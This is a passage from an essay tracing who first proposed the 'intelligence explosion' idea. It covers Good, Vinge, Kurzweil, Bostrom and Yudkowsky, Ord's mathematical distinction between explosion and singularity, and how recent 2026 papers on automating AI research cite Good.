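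Vinge saw Good's runaway as the essence of the singularity, which makes it easier to argue that their concepts were the same. But Vinge's singularity doesn't require an artificial mind. A fairer entry would credit Good with the argument that Vinge later made central to the singularity.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was more cautious in *Superintelligence* (2014), a widely read book on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that Good "might have been the first" to state the essentials of the scenario. Campbell's stories of the 1930s, in which machines design better machines, don't refute this, because "might" allows for an earlier writer. Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses, so he didn't have to decide whether Good and Vinge had described the same thing.

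Bostrom's wording is the safest of the three, but not the most informative. It leaves open who first stated the scenario and doesn't show readers how much evidence there is for Good. Good's lecture, 1962 chapter and paper are a dated record of the argument in his own words, and no earlier document is known to give all of it as a serious forecast. A historian could be more definite than Bostrom about what Good did and keep "might" for the claim that he was first.

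The online encyclopedia merges the two ideas differently. Its current article calls Good's intelligence explosion the "most popular version" of the singularity hypothesis and describes generations of machines that appear "more and more rapidly". Good never gave a timetable for successive machines. Solomonoff in 1985 and Vinge in 1993 argued that progress would accelerate, so the editors credit Good with a premise that came from others.

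Besides von Neumann and Good, the same article lists two other claimants to being first, Campbell's *The Last Evolution* and the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Mahendra Prasad argued in *AI Magazine* in 2019 that Condorcet was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and model it mathematically. Condorcet died in 1794 and can't have had anything like Good's machines in mind, so counting him means widening Good's definition of "intelligence explosion" to cover minds in general. All four claims can appear together because the editors treat accelerating progress, runaway machine design and the end of prediction as parts of one subject.

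In the excerpt from his book that Gizmodo published, Barrat called Good's argument a "simple and elegant proof" and said people rarely leave it out of discussions of AI and the singularity. His comment on Good's influence is fair, but "proof" is too strong for an argument that depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which could be false.

### Kurzweil's curve and Good's machines

Journalists have also combined Good's argument with Kurzweil's forecasts. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil noticed in the mid-1980s that computing was getting cheaper faster than implied by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He concluded that this process was heading towards the intelligence explosion "foreseen by Good".

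The magazine reports that computing power has grown by a factor of 20 quadrillion in 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months on average. People did most of the design work behind this growth, whereas Good's explosion starts when machines take over the design. The historical record can therefore help estimate when the hardware might be ready, but not whether an explosion will follow.

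The comparison has some basis. The magazine quotes Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he argues that taking people out of AI development would "unlock stunning rates of progress" because computers work much faster than people. That is close to Solomonoff's speed explosion and compatible with Good's argument, but Kurzweil combined it with a trend he had already been following for decades.

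The New Republic also jokes that there was "no schedule until Kurzweil started writing about it". But in 1958, more than thirty years before Kurzweil's first book, Good told an audience at IBM that a really useful artificial brain might arrive in about 1978, a date that proved wrong.

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of merging in 2007. He argued that people were using "singularity" for three ideas that conflict with one another:

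- Technology improves along a smooth accelerating curve, which people can extend into the future. This is Kurzweil's view.
- Intelligence greater than ours makes the future impossible to predict. This is Vinge's view.
- Minds that improve minds set off a runaway. This is Good's view.

Crediting Vinge, Good and Kurzweil alike with "the singularity" hides their disagreements. If Vinge is right, nobody can extend Kurzweil's curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while Good's argument implies that the curve should bend sharply upwards once machines do the designing. The conflict is only partial, though, because Kurzweil could be right about the trend up to the first superhuman machine and Good right about what happens afterwards.

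### An explosion without a singularity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) gives a mathematical reason to distinguish the terms. He notes that futurists use "singularity" for various pivotal moments, "often with an almost mystical undertone". He uses the word only for a point at which a model's curve goes to infinity on a definite date.

Economists often model self-improving AI with this equation:

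rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the AI's capability, *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a singularity.

Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A* instead, capability outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. The number of doublings grows exponentially.

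A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a machine's ability takes one year to double the first time. The table gives the total time for later doublings under three patterns of waiting times. The middle pattern is close to how Ord's equation behaves.

| Waiting time for each doubling, in years | 10 doublings | 1,000 doublings | 1,000,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 ... | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
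| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

In the middle row, each doubling is quicker than the one before, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no final date. In the bottom row, the total can't exceed two years. Only the bottom row contains a singularity, although the middle row would be just as overwhelming to live through.

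Ord gives the most weight to generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI to its successor. If that time has a fixed minimum, capability can't become infinite by any definite date, however large each improvement is. Training a model and running experiments both take time, so he expects the fastest period of growth to end when the generation time can't shrink any further. He doesn't expect infinite capability in any case, and he treats a singularity in a mathematical model as a sign that some new factor must take over before the date of the singularity.

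Good predicted the explosion without saying anything about generation times, so crediting him with a singularity in the mathematical sense gives him a stronger claim than he made. Ord also thinks the conditions for such a singularity are harder to meet than economists' models suggest. Public usage has moved toward a weaker sense of the word. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as part of an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

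### Whom papers of 2025 and 2026 credit

Ord separates the credits more clearly than most writers do. He writes that Good "introduced the idea of AI systems increasing their own intelligence" and cites the 1965 paper. He cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and Solomonoff, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for early mathematical models.

Ord's description of Good's idea shifts it towards self-improvement, as Yudkowsky's summary did. Ord also says the possibility of the process repeating is "implicit" in Good's explosion, although Good came closer to stating it elsewhere in the same paper.

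*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites Good in a footnote and dates his paper to 1966. The report is narrower than Good's paper and separates three feedback loops that could drive an explosion. In one of them, AI improves the software used to develop better AI. Citing Good is therefore appropriate for the general idea but not for the three types.

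The most prominent recent paper is by 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, begin with the statement that computer scientists "have long theorized" that AI systems would design ever-better successors and rapidly outnumber, outpace and outperform humans. They name nobody in the sentence, but its notes lead to three sources:

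- Good's 1965 paper, which they date to 1966
- Turing's radio talk of 1951
- an article by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, published in *Science* in March 2026

Good's paper supports the part about machines designing successors, while Turing's talk supports only the part about outpacing humans. The *Science* article came out six months before the paper that cites it, so it can't show that anyone has "long" held the theory. The article's title, "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion", also implies earlier explosions, which can't be true in Good's sense.

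The sentence as a whole is defensible, because Good's work alone supports it. But a reader who assumes that all three sources support all of it would think that Turing had stated the argument first. Chan and colleagues never say this, but putting several references after one sentence gives that impression.

They cite Good again in the conclusion, this time alone, for the claim that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in human history. The citation is apt, since Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make.

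Chan and colleagues also redefine Good's term "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good's definition requires machines to leave human intelligence far behind but doesn't specify a speed. A slow series of ever-better machines would satisfy Good's argument but wouldn't count under the newer definition. A burst of rapid progress might count, even if it ended before machines had surpassed people at everything.

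The newer definition lets them ask whether each gain in research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a question Good couldn't ask. They cite estimates from three areas of AI research in which it does, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if those returns lasted after full automation and nothing else slowed it. They warn that the data are limited, and that long training runs or a shortage of computing power could still slow progress. None of this comes from Good, and they don't attribute it to him.

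The Centre for the Governance of AI released *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September 2026. The paper's summary page puts "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks but doesn't name Good. A summary for policymakers doesn't need a history of the idea, and omitting its origin at least avoids a wrong attribution. But readers can no longer tell from the quotation marks that a particular person coined the phrase.

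Hinton was similarly unspecific when he posted about the paper on X on 3 October. In *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Dong (董, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the concept of an intelligence explosion set off by recursive self-improvement is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Good described the concept at IBM nearly 68 years earlier, though the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is only about 25 years old.
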